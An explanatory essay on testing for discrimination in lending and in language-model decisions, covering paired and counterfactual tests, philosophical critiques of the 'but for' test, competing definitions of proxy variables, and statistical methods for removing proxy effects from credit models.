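In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether telling two language models not to discriminate would stop them from doing so. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in eight versions each, one for every combination of two sexes and four races, and in a ninth "blind" version that mentioned neither. The instructions reduced the differences between groups but did not remove them, and both models still favoured Black people.

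The instructions also moved the models' answers further from the answers they gave to the blind version:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The figures are average distances in log-odds. A distance of 1.34 is enough to raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 79%, and 2.49 is enough to raise it to 92%. An instruction can shrink the difference between Black and white applicants and still distort the answers for both, for example by making a "yes" more likely for everyone. A paired test with two names would not reveal this, because it compares one race with another and doesn't include a file that omits race. The models came much closer to their blind answers when they had access to a fresh copy's answer based on a file without race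 or sex.

Christian and Mazor adapted their scenarios from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which had reached a more hopeful conclusion. Tamkin and colleagues put 70 kinds of decision to Claude 2.0, an early model, and varied the person's age, sex and race to make 9,450 questions. The model favoured women and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. Race had a smaller effect when a name signalled it than when the question stated it.

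Telling Claude 2.0 that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore the person's traits, cut the average effect to about 0.15 in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance to about 54%. The new answers had a correlation of about 92% with the old ones, which suggested that the instruction had done little damage. But the prompts for the old answers had included each person's race and sex, so Christian and Mazor's comparison with answers given without that information is the better check on whether a trait still affects a model's answers.

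### Earlier tests of lenders and loan files

Paired tests are older than language models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces the name-based version to labour economics, where researchers sent employers résumés that were identical except for the name and got more replies for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. In *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016) ran a similar correspondence study on US mortgage lenders, who were less likely to answer requests for information from people with Black-sounding names. Such a study can detect unequal treatment that doesn't appear in application data, since a person who gets no reply may not apply, but it cannot show whether the lender would have approved them.

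Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, brought the method to loan files. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and gave each one two races and three credit scores, which made 6,000 files. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In further experiments, the researchers removed the statement of race and signalled it through a name, or through a city with a large or small Black population. Bowen and colleagues reported these disadvantages for Black applicants in slides from January 2026:

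| Signal of race | Lower approval rate | Higher interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the file | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City | 0.3 points (not statistically significant) | 0.06 points |

When the file stated the applicant's race, the approval gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the difference in interest rates from 0.35 points to 0.14.

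In a separate sample of 1,000 loans, Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments. A lender therefore could not have justified charging Black borrowers more as statistical discrimination, that is, as an accurate response to a difference in risk.

Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns in Bowen and colleagues' tests, but Claude 2.0 favoured Black people when answering Tamkin and colleagues' questions, and Gemma treated both groups alike. The wording of the task matters too. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found larger racial differences in interest rates with a bare request than with one that cast the model as a loan officer. These studies do not show that language models in general favour or disfavour a group, so a lender has to test its own model on the kind of files it handles.

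### The "but for" test and its circularity

Courts and philosophers often express the idea behind the paired test using the phrase "but for". An applicant suffers a disadvantage because of her sex if she would not have suffered it but for being a woman.

The test can miss discrimination when the decision would have been the same for another reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager fires an employee for being a woman, but a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for giving trade secrets to a competitor. She would have lost her job even if she had been a man, yet the first manager discriminated against her. Similarly, a prejudiced loan officer may refuse an applicant from group B whose debts would have led to a refusal anyway. Researchers who submit only applications that would be refused regardless of group will find no discrimination at such a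 lender, so paired tests need applications near the borderline.

The philosopher Lily Hu has raised a deeper problem, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a case of sexual harassment. A manager makes advances to an employee, she rejects them, and the manager fires her. Most people would call this sex discrimination. The argument that the "but for" test cannot establish this runs as follows:

1. The test compares what happened with an imagined case in which the employee is a man and everything else is the same.
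2. "Everything else" includes facts closely tied to her sex, such as the manager's attraction to her. Someone has to decide whether to hold that attraction fixed.
3. If the manager is attracted to the male employee too, the same advances, rejection and firing follow. The firing was then not because of her sex.
4. If the manager is not attracted to the male employee, there are no advances and no firing. The firing was then because of her sex.
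5. The right choice depends on whether suffering for someone's sexual attraction to you counts as suffering because of your sex. But that is what the test was supposed to find out.

The US Supreme Court also had to choose what to hold fixed in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a case about employees fired for being gay or transgender. According to *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* (2020), the employers argued that sexual orientation is a different trait from sex and should be held fixed. On that view, the right comparison for a man attracted to men is a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The Court instead compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and ruled in 2020 that the firings were sex discrimination. Both sides used the "but for" test but held different traits fixed.

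When testing a lender's decisions, the result can depend on whether the researcher holds income fixed. Suppose a lender decides by income alone, and an applicant from group B earns little but would have earned more in group A. If the researcher changes the applicant's group and holds income fixed, the chance of approval stays at about 7%, so group membership made no difference. If the researcher lets income change too, the chance rises to 90%, so group membership made nearly all the difference. Choosing between these results requires deciding whether a refusal for low income counts as a refusal for being in group B when group membership caused the low income.

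A causal analyst can reply that the reasoning isn't circular, because there are two separate questions, each with a definite answer. Holding income fixed measures the direct effect of group membership, while letting it change measures the total effect. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the test has no answer. But the analyst also concedes Hu's main point, since nothing in the test shows which effect counts as discrimination.

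### Whether race can change while everything else stays the same

Even the direct effect makes sense only if race is separate from the features held fixed. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann denies that it is in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). She criticises researchers who look for a "treatment effect of race", as if they could change a person's race the way a doctor gives a drug to one of two identical patients. Earlier critics had mostly objected that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu object that race and sex are partly made up of the social features that the experiment holds fixed.

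Being unmarried is part of being a bachelor, not an effect of it, so nobody could study bachelors by changing whether someone is a bachelor while holding marital status fixed. Suppose a loan applicant grew up in a segregated Black neighbourhood, attended a historically Black university and still lives near their parents. If these facts are effects of the applicant's race, a researcher can hold them fixed and change the race. If they are part of being Black in the United States, the "white" version of the file describes a white person with an unusual life, and comparing the two versions does not isolate race.

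Hu applied this criticism to the résumé experiment, as *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) recounts, and to algorithm audits that estimate direct effects in the same way. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) considers whether also counting indirect effects would better reflect what it is like to live as a member of a race. That would bring income and neighbourhood back into the analysis, but the analyst would again have to say which routes are unfair.

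### What the replies save and give up

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger has defended paired tests by arguing that many of them change a signal of race rather than race itself. The researcher changes the name on an application and sees whether the lender responds, so nobody has to imagine the same person living as a member of another race. The tests can therefore show how a lender treats the information it sees. A lender that approves a file under one name and refuses it under another needs to explain the difference on almost any theory of race, because hardly anyone thinks a name should affect a loan.

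However, the result applies only to the signal that was varied. Bowen and colleagues found a much larger approval gap when the file stated race than when a name signalled it, and neither gap is the single effect of race. A name may also suggest class, religion or country of birth. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared ways of signalling race using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement, and recorded how each changed the models' answers.

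How a request signalled race mattered more than which race it signalled. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, while the changes for a single group had a correlation of only about 0.66 across different kinds of signal. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some signals and white users with others. A lender that tests only names could miss a bias that appears when an applicant writes in African American English.

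Another reply is that the relevant cause is perceived race, meaning what the loan officer takes the applicant's race to be. This explains why different signals have different effects, since some convey race more clearly than others. It also covers mistakes, such as when a loan officer refuses a white applicant whom the officer believes to be Black. But it leaves open what people perceive when they perceive race. If a Black-sounding name leads a loan officer to expect a poorer family and therefore to refuse the loan, someone has to decide whether the officer responded to race or to class. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that any such study needs a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, but does not claim that testing for discrimination is impossible or misguided.

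The philosopher Fabian Beigang has recommended using matched pairs. The researcher finds real people from each group who are alike in the relevant respects and compares how the lender treated them, without having to imagine any changes to them. In the loan example, the researcher can match each of group B's 400 high earners with one of group A's 700, and each of group A's 300 low earners with one of group B's 600. Group B's applicants do 10 points worse in both sets of pairs.

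But the researcher still has to choose which respects are relevant, so Hu's question about income also applies to choosing whom to match. Matched real people may differ in unrecorded ways, a problem that invented files avoid. And because group A has too few low earners, the comparison leaves out 300 low earners from group B, the applicants for whom the difference in incomes matters most.

The circularity argument therefore succeeds against using the "but for" test to define discrimination. It is a much weaker objection to using a paired test as evidence, provided the testers say what they held fixed and why. Their choice is easy to defend when they change only a name or a ticked box, but deciding whether to hold income or neighbourhood fixed requires the judgement about legitimate features that the test seemed to make unnecessary.

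### Why indirect discrimination passes the test

The lender that decides by income alone would pass every paired test that holds income fixed. Changing the group listed on all of group B's files would not change any decisions, and the 25-point approval gap would remain.

Indirect discrimination works through the features that the researcher holds fixed, so more pairs or better signals would not help to detect it. An employer with a minimum height treats a man and a woman of the same height alike, so pairs matched on height cannot show that the rule disadvantages women. To find the disadvantage, the researcher has to compare how many men and women fall below the minimum, and then ask whether the job requires that height.

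The lender's intent doesn't change the test result either. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from certain postcodes, and chose those postcodes to keep out group B. It would refuse two applicants with the same address and different names alike.

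## Telling a legitimate predictor from a proxy

A lender that deletes ethnicity from its data can still treat members of group B worse because of where they live, what they buy or which college they attended. Lawyers and computer scientists call a feature that stands in for a protected attribute a proxy, but they disagree about what makes a feature a proxy. A postcode may contain information about local jobs and house prices, or may only indicate who is likely to belong to group B.

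### How a blind model recovers the attribute

Suppose a lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, split equally between two postcodes, North and South. Group A makes up 80% of the borrowers in North and 20% in South. In both postcodes, 90% of group A and 80% of group B repaid their loans.

| Postcode | Borrowers from A | Repaid | Borrowers from B | Repaid | Repayment rate, both groups |
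|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 720 | 200 | 160 | 88% |
| South | 200 | 180 | 800 | 640 | 82% |

Postcode predicts nothing within either group. But a model with no data on group membership learns only the last column:

North: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%

South: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%

If the lender approves anyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying, it will approve everyone from North and nobody from South. If new applicants from each group are split between North and South as before, it will approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points. A lender that used group membership openly would approve all of group A and none of group B, a gap of 100 points. Deleting the attribute therefore removes only 40 points of the gap.

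The blind lender also refuses the members of group A who live in South, although they repay 90% of the time, and approves the members of group B who live in North, who repay 80% of the time. It still has a commercial reason to use postcode, because a score based on postcode has an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.50 if the lender used neither postcode nor group membership. A score based on group membership would have an AUC of 0.60.

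The same thing happens when a model learns from past decisions instead of repayments. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine a clerk who sets interest rates by salary and race:

Rate = base rate − salary − race

Each feature is a number that measures how far the applicant is from the average, and race is positive for white applicants. If salary is unrelated to race but ZIP code has a correlation of r with it, a model trained on the clerk's decisions without race will learn:

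Rate = base rate − salary − r × ZIP code

The clerk never considered ZIP code. The model gives it weight only because race is missing, and the weight grows with the correlation.

With more data, a model has more ways to find proxies for a banned attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) argues that proxies are virtually inevitable when the banned attribute contains predictive information that the permitted data cannot supply more directly. For example, an insurer's model without access to genetic test results or family history may reconstruct some of the same information from television viewing, spending and location.

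### Close correlation

The simplest definition of a proxy is a feature that correlates strongly with the protected attribute. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, makes close correlation part of its definition. A definition based only on correlation would include features that a model ignores, so *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy discrimination by the proxies a system uses.

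Someone still has to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected trait to count as a proxy, and in which direction to measure the correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiring algorithm that marks down graduates of certain women's colleges because past graduates did badly as software engineers. Nearly everyone who attended these colleges is a woman, but most women attended other colleges or none.

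The US Supreme Court faced a similar mismatch in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs at a time when almost all veterans were men. The Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because the non-veterans who lost out included both men and women.

Correlation coefficients, which are 0 for unrelated features and 1 for a perfect match, can be misleading in such cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 female applicants went to a women's college and none of 1,000 male applicants did. The correlation between sex and attending such a college is only 0.10, although attendance reveals an applicant's sex with certainty. By comparison, group has a correlation of 0.30 with income in the loan example and 0.60 with postcode in the postcode example. A threshold low enough to flag attendance at a women's college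 would therefore also flag income.

### Prediction through the attribute

Prince and Schwarcz look at why a feature is useful. They count a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group as proxy discrimination if its usefulness comes "at least in part" from that disadvantage. This can happen because someone wants to harm the group, or because group membership predicts something the decision-maker cares about.

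In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for better access for African Americans to tests for BRCA variants, genetic variants that raise the risk of some cancers. Membership probably predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. If the insurer added each person's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. If the insurer added race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before, so it is not a proxy for race, even though most of the customers charged more are Black.

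A lender that knows which group its past borrowers belong to can therefore test a feature by adding group membership to the model and checking how much predictive power the feature loses. In the postcode example, the difference between North and South falls from 6 points to zero, so postcode is purely a proxy. For the women's colleges, an employer can compare their graduates with other women. If the two groups do equally well as engineers, the colleges predicted performance only because they revealed sex.

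Income would probably keep most of its predictive power, since low earners in either group have less money for repayments. But it might lose some, because group B earns less and may also default more often for reasons missing from the records. Some of the apparent effect of income would then reflect group membership.

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three reasons why group membership might predict an outcome, and the reason affects what a lender can do about it:

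- **Causal.** The attribute itself produces the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease produces the disease. More data will not make such an attribute less useful. It is hard to think of a way in which ethnicity could cause default like this, without involving anything else.
- **Opaque.** The attribute stands in for something that nobody can yet measure well. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Insurers that record sudden braking have less need for sex or its proxies.
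- **Indirect.** The attribute stands in for something measurable that the model lacks. If group B defaults more often only because its members have less in savings, a lender that records savings no longer gains anything from guessing who belongs to group B.

Collecting more data could therefore reduce proxy use in the last two cases. But Prince and Schwarcz doubt that this is always worth the loss of privacy, because a company might need large amounts of social, medical and personal data to eliminate indirect proxies.

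### Past injustice and intention

Hellman, whose argument about compounding injustice could count against using income, has also proposed an account of proxies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she considers a feature a proxy for a group if it picks out the people it does because of past discrimination or injustice against that group. On this account, ZIP code is a proxy for race in the United States because housing discrimination and segregation help explain who lives where.

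To apply this account to the postcode example, we would need to know why members of group B live in South. Postcode is a proxy if landlords kept them out of North, but not if they settled in South to be near relatives, even though the model uses postcode only as a sign of group membership. Income is a proxy to the extent that group B earns less because of unfair pay. Attendance at a women's college is a proxy if graduates went there because other universities excluded women.

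The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a proxy need not correlate with the attribute. The encyclopedia groups her view with Hellman's, among accounts that look at why features and groups are connected. Suppose a bank drew a boundary around a district decades ago to avoid lending to group B, and still refuses everyone inside it. Group B now makes up the same share of the district as of the rest of the city. A statistical test would find no proxy, but the old hostility still explains the refusals, so an account without a correlation requirement can count the boundary as a proxy. It is difficult for such an account to say when the history stops mattering, since many ordinary lending rules have some unjust episode in their past.

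Others hold that intention makes a feature a proxy. In *Feeney*, the Court found no evidence that the legislature had adopted the preference in order to exclude women. The 2026 US wording on proxies in credit also refers to intention. On this view, a lender that chose postcodes to keep out group B used a proxy. A lender whose model found the same postcodes by itself did not, although applicants in South lose the same loans in both cases.

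An intention test also has to specify which intentions count. A lender might start counting rent payments because it hopes to approve more applicants from group B. It has deliberately chosen a neutral feature for its effect on a protected group, but it does not mean to harm anyone. US legal scholars disagree about whether universities, banks and employers may use neutral criteria to reduce racial disparities. Hellman and Sonja Starr argue that they may, while Brian Fitzpatrick disagrees.

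### A postcode that also tracks wealth

Real postcodes are rarely as uninformative as the one in the example. Suppose people in North have more savings, so that members of both groups repay 4 points more often there than in South:

| Postcode | Group A repays | Group B repays | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| South | 88% | 78% | 80% |

A model that doesn't use applicants' group membership finds a difference of 10 points between the postcodes. Adding group membership reduces the difference to 4 points, so 4 points are due to the postcode itself and the other 6 to differences in which groups live there.

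The encyclopedia attributes to Prince and Schwarcz the view that a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome *only* because it correlates with the attribute, and objects that ZIP code would then not count, since it also tracks wealth and income. ZIP code is not a proxy under that wording, but Prince and Schwarcz's article says "at least in part" rather than "only", which makes it one. This broader definition covers a great many features. If a feature correlates with group membership, and group membership adds anything to the prediction, the feature will usually absorb some of the group's effect when a lender leaves group membership out of the model.

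The accounts give these answers for the four features:

| Account | Postcode that predicts nothing within groups | Postcode that also tracks wealth | Women's college | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close correlation | Yes, if 0.60 is enough | Yes, if 0.60 is enough | Depends on the direction measured | Only with a low threshold |
| Predicts only through the attribute | Yes | No | Yes, if graduates do as well as other women | No |
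| Predicts partly through the attribute | Yes | Yes | Yes, if controlling for sex weakens the link | Probably, to a small degree |
| Past injustice | Yes, if discrimination explains who lives where | Same | Yes, if exclusion explains who went there | Yes, as far as unfair pay explains who earns less |
| Intention | Only if chosen to select by group | Same | Same | Same |

The size of the proxy effect is more useful to a lender adjusting a model than a yes-or-no answer about whether postcode is a proxy. The lender can keep the 4 points that postcode predicts within each group and remove the 6 that come from its correlation with group membership. The injustice account also casts doubt on the 4 points. If group B lives in South because landlords elsewhere excluded its members, and living there makes it harder to save, then using even an accurate local effect prolongs the harm of that exclusion.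 Adjusting for group membership can't settle whether the lender may use that effect.

### Rules about inputs

A regulator could try to avoid these calculations by banning the likely proxies along with the attribute. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, tested this idea on simulated data based on the Boston mortgage applications. They trained a model on 2,000 borrowers with about 50 features each, then used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 others. The predictions differed between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers, and removing race from the model barely changed the differences. Also removing the ten features most correlated with race reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

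This is good evidence that banning inputs does little to close a gap, but it does not show that the remaining gap came from proxies. Gillis and Spiess built the simulation so that race had no effect on default beyond the other features. Much of the remaining gap could therefore reflect ordinary differences in finances, which a lender may be entitled to consider.

A regulator would also need a principle for choosing which further features to ban. It could exclude anything with no logical connection to default, but Gillis and Spiess point out that nobody knows exactly what causes default, so the choice would depend on intuition. Machine learning selects features because they predict well, whether or not anyone can explain why. Prince and Schwarcz add that banning the obvious proxies leads a model to use less obvious ones.

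Excluding race or sex from a model can even make matters worse. If credit scores give too little recognition to loans from outside mainstream banks, and minority borrowers use such loans more, the same score may indicate a different risk of default for different groups. A model that includes race can learn to give the score less weight for minority borrowers, while a model that excludes it must use one weight for everyone. Some evidence suggests that including sex can help women in a similar way.

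Another type of input rule requires a plausible causal explanation for each feature. Prince and Schwarcz discuss life insurers that analyse applicants' photographs. Stained teeth may indicate smoking, and baggy eyes may indicate a lack of sleep, but nobody has a credible explanation of how hairstyle could affect mortality. New York's financial regulator warned life insurers in 2019 that using outside data with no demonstrable causal link to mortality could be unfair discrimination. Since some models use as many as 70,000 variables, Prince and Schwarcz would require explanations only for the most influential ones.

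Such a rule would identify hairstyle as a proxy, but it would miss some postcodes. Prince and Schwarcz write that a variable with a causal link to the outcome cannot be acting as a proxy. The postcode that tracks wealth is a counterexample, at least under their own definition. The lender could truthfully explain that people in North have more savings, but 6 of the model's 10 points would still come from group membership.

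### Averaging the attribute out

A more precise method trains the model with the protected attribute, then prevents that attribute from affecting anyone's score. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a version of this for any setting where factors such as race, sex and age are prohibited. In the original postcode example, the method has two steps.

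First, the lender fits a model that includes both postcode and group:

Chance of repaying = 80% + 10 points if in group A + 0 points if in North

Postcode no longer has to stand in for group, so its weight falls to zero. Second, the lender gives every applicant the population average for group membership. Half the population belongs to group A, so:

Chance of repaying = 80% + 0.5 × 10 = 85%

Everyone in both postcodes gets a prediction of 85%. The lender should not simply delete the group term after training, because that would lower everyone's prediction to 80%, 5 points below the true average.

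With the postcode that tracks wealth, the first step gives a baseline of 78%, plus 10 points for group A and 4 for North. Averaging out the group then gives 87% for North and 83% for South, compared with 90% and 80% in the blind model. Banning postcode would have given 85% for both and lost the 4-point difference that the lender has some reason to count. This illustrates Pope and Sydnor's claim that their method predicts better than a ban on contentious variables.

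This method predicts less accurately than a model that uses everything, as IZA World of Labor (2021) acknowledges when it suggests the method for programs that profile jobseekers. Borrowers in South repay 80% of the time, so a prediction of 83% is too optimistic. A prediction of 87% for North is too pessimistic. A lender that sets interest rates by these predictions will charge borrowers in South too little to cover their defaults and borrowers in North more than necessary.

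The effect on approvals depends on the cut-off. If the lender requires an 82% chance of repaying, the blind model approves only North and the averaged model approves both postcodes, so the 60-point gap disappears. If the lender requires 85%, both models approve only North, and the gap stays at 60 points even though the proxy effect is gone.

Grabowicz, Takatsu and Lafuerza (2019) developed a closely related method in *Supervised learning algorithms resilient to discriminatory data perturbations*. The lender calculates each applicant's score once for every group and averages the scores, instead of giving each applicant an average group. Both methods give the same result in a simple additive model like the ones above, but their results can differ in a more complex model. The 2019 method searches for the weights that make the average most accurate, while the method in *Marrying Fairness and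 Explainability in Supervised Learning* weights each group by its share of the population.

Grabowicz and colleagues simulated decisions that depended directly on a protected attribute, then gradually increased the correlation between that attribute and a permitted feature. When they dropped the attribute before training, the permitted feature gained influence as the correlation rose. Its influence stayed close to what it had been in the full model when they instead trained with the attribute and then averaged it out. UMass Amherst's *How to train models that do not propagate discrimination?* describes this method as a middle course between dropping the attribute and forcing equal outcomes, because it lets an employer count a relevant degree even if one group is more likely to have it.

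Averaging out the attribute does not correct a permitted feature that is a product of discrimination. If employers underpay group B, income will still predict repayment within each group and will keep its weight. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest either leaving out such a feature or correcting it first. In their example, salary depends on both skills and race. The lender models salary, averages race out of it, and uses the corrected salary in a second model, from which it also averages out race. Skills then determine the interest rate. Like Chiappa and Gillam's correction of incomes, this method will probably make predictions of repayment less accurate.

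*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) applied a variant to a US survey of mortgage borrowers. Lam trained a model with race and then scored every applicant as if they were White. A second model left out race and 89 of the 1,012 other features because those features correlated with being Black. This second model was considerably less accurate than one that used everything. Scoring everyone as White recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the original postcode example, scoring everyone as White would predict 90% for everyone instead of 85%, so a lender would have to adjust its cut-off or overestimate repayment.

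The variant has trouble with features that occur in only one group. Lam gives the example of historically Black colleges, which very few White people attend, so the data can't be used to estimate how a White graduate of one would repay. Women's colleges are an even clearer case, because a lender that scored everyone as male would need to predict how men from women's colleges repay. An additive model can make that prediction by comparing women who attended these colleges with women who didn't, but only by assuming that the college would have had the same effect on men. Lam recommends removing or replacing feature values that occur in only one group.

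Lam also assumes that traditional credit data, such as payment history, measure creditworthiness and do not act as proxies. But Prince and Schwarcz's proposed test applies to payment history as much as to postcode.

### Blind models trained to equalise outcomes

Other methods also use the protected attribute in training and hide it when the model makes decisions, but they are designed to bring the groups' approval rates together. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) criticise these methods because a model can equalise the rates only by guessing each applicant's group.

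In one simulation, an employer had hired people purely for their work experience. Women had about 5 years of experience on average and men about 11, so women's hiring rate was 26% of men's. Women also had longer hair. A model trained to equalise the rates raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's, but it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men with less. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

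In a second test, Lipton and colleagues took records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's program and changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections, to imitate past bias. The equalising method, which was meant to help women, then turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections. Five of the 43 were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

Lipton and colleagues prove that if an organisation wants more equal rates, it loses the least accuracy by openly using a different cut-off for each group. On the admissions data, separate cut-offs could make the rates almost equal while losing less than another percentage point of accuracy. They also keep the ranking within each group intact, so no woman loses her place for having short hair. But they treat people differently because of a protected attribute, which the blind methods were designed to avoid. Lipton and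 colleagues reply that blindness is partly an illusion, since a powerful model can reproduce any group-based rule if the other features reveal group membership.

This criticism does not apply to averaging out in the same way. Hair length adds nothing to a prediction that already uses experience and sex, so the averaged model would ignore it. But that model would leave most of the hiring gap in place, because men had more experience.

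### Why avoiding proxies may require protected data

A lender that has never recorded its borrowers' ethnicity cannot run the test or make the correction. In the original postcode example, it would see that 88% of borrowers in North repaid and 82% in South. It would see the same figures if postcode were a genuine predictor and borrowers repaid 88% of the time in North and 82% in South, whatever their group. With only repayment rates by postcode, the lender cannot distinguish this case from the original one, where postcode is purely a proxy, however many borrowers it adds.

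The lender needs data on group membership only to train the model, not to assess new applicants, and could keep the data away from the staff and software that make decisions. Prince and Schwarcz still see several dangers. A company that measures how well ethnicity predicts default might be tempted to discriminate deliberately. People may find it degrading to have a company calculate the effect of their ethnicity. Regulators may lack the expertise to check that a company has carried out the procedure honestly.

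Lam notes that the US equal credit opportunity regulation bars lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", with exceptions for purposes such as monitoring and self-testing. A lender might therefore be allowed to use data on race or sex to discover that postcode is a proxy, but not to train a model that corrects for it.

When lenders lack data on borrowers' race, analysts sometimes estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are especially poor for testing whether postcode is a proxy for race. If analysts guessed each borrower's group from the address alone, they would give everyone in North an 80% chance of belonging to group A and everyone in South a 20% chance. The guess would contain exactly the same information as the postcode, so no model could separate their effects. Surnames help only as far as they distinguish members of the two groups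 who live in the same place.

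## Testing whether accurate prediction needs the gap

A lender may defend its approval gap by arguing that if group B defaults more often, any accurate model will approve fewer of its members. The lender's records can partly confirm or refute this.

### Scores that work less well for some groups

A single AUC for all borrowers can hide a large difference between groups, so the first check is how well the score ranks people within each group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, did this for US mortgage applicants. They linked 2009 to 2017 credit reports for 50 million people with marketing data, property records and information about lenders. They estimated ethnicity from names and addresses, and counted the bottom quarter of applicants by income as low earners. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others,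 and 9% lower for low earners than for higher earners.

One possible cause of the gap was the scoring formula, since a single model has to fit everyone and most of the data come from the majority. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants and found that neither fitting a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight made much difference.

Differences in applicants' credit files accounted for 46% of the AUC gap between minority and other applicants. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, which made their future repayment harder to predict. Most of the remaining gap arose among people who had never defaulted, possibly because minority borrowers'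 incomes are less stable.

### How noise leads to refusals

A noisy score can lower a group's approval rate even if it is too high as often as it is too low. Suppose the average applicant from group B has an 80% chance of repaying, and one applicant's credit file suggests 95%. A sensible lender takes both figures into account, and gives the file less weight if such files are unreliable:

Reliable file: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

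Noisy file: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

With a cut-off of 90%, the lender approves this applicant only if the file is reliable. Noise also raises the estimate for applicants with bad files, but only towards 80%, so it can't lift them above the cut-off.

Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending on this principle. In the model, lenders approve about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. Making scores as precise for minority applicants as for others would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points and close about half of the gap in approval rates. For low earners the increase would be only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also identify risky applicants whom lenders now approve by mistake.

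About half of the gap for minority applicants exists because prediction is not accurate enough, which is nearly the opposite of the lender's defence that accurate prediction requires the gap. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are. A lender could also fairly reply that it did not create the thin credit files and cannot add the missing information on its own.

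### Missing and mistaken outcomes

Lenders have no repayment records for refused applicants, which can distort a comparison of AUCs between groups. If a lender has been stricter with group B, its borrowers from that group will have a narrower range of scores, and the scores will appear to rank them less accurately.

Blattner and Nelson got around this by looking at applicants' other debts. Nearly all refused applicants had a credit card, car loan or similar debt, so the researchers could check whether those applicants fell at least 90 days behind on it within two years. This is an imperfect substitute, since people may miss a card payment but keep up with a mortgage. However, the two kinds of default were highly correlated among approved applicants.

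They also studied applicants close to the cut-off. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before one of these examinations. The additional borrowers are people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. Among them, about 6.9% of minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the others. This comparison avoids the problem with average repayment rates in Becker's outcome test, and it shows no sign that banks held minority applicants to a higher standard. A bank can therefore apply the same standard to everyone and still have a gap that better data would reduce.

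Recorded outcomes can also be wrong, as with the prejudiced debt collector described earlier. Suppose 10 of 100 borrowers in each group default, but the collector falsely records defaults for 4 more people in group B. A model that predicts a 14% default rate for group B will match the records, while a model that correctly predicts 10% will look too optimistic. Testing the models on more records from the same collector would repeat the error.

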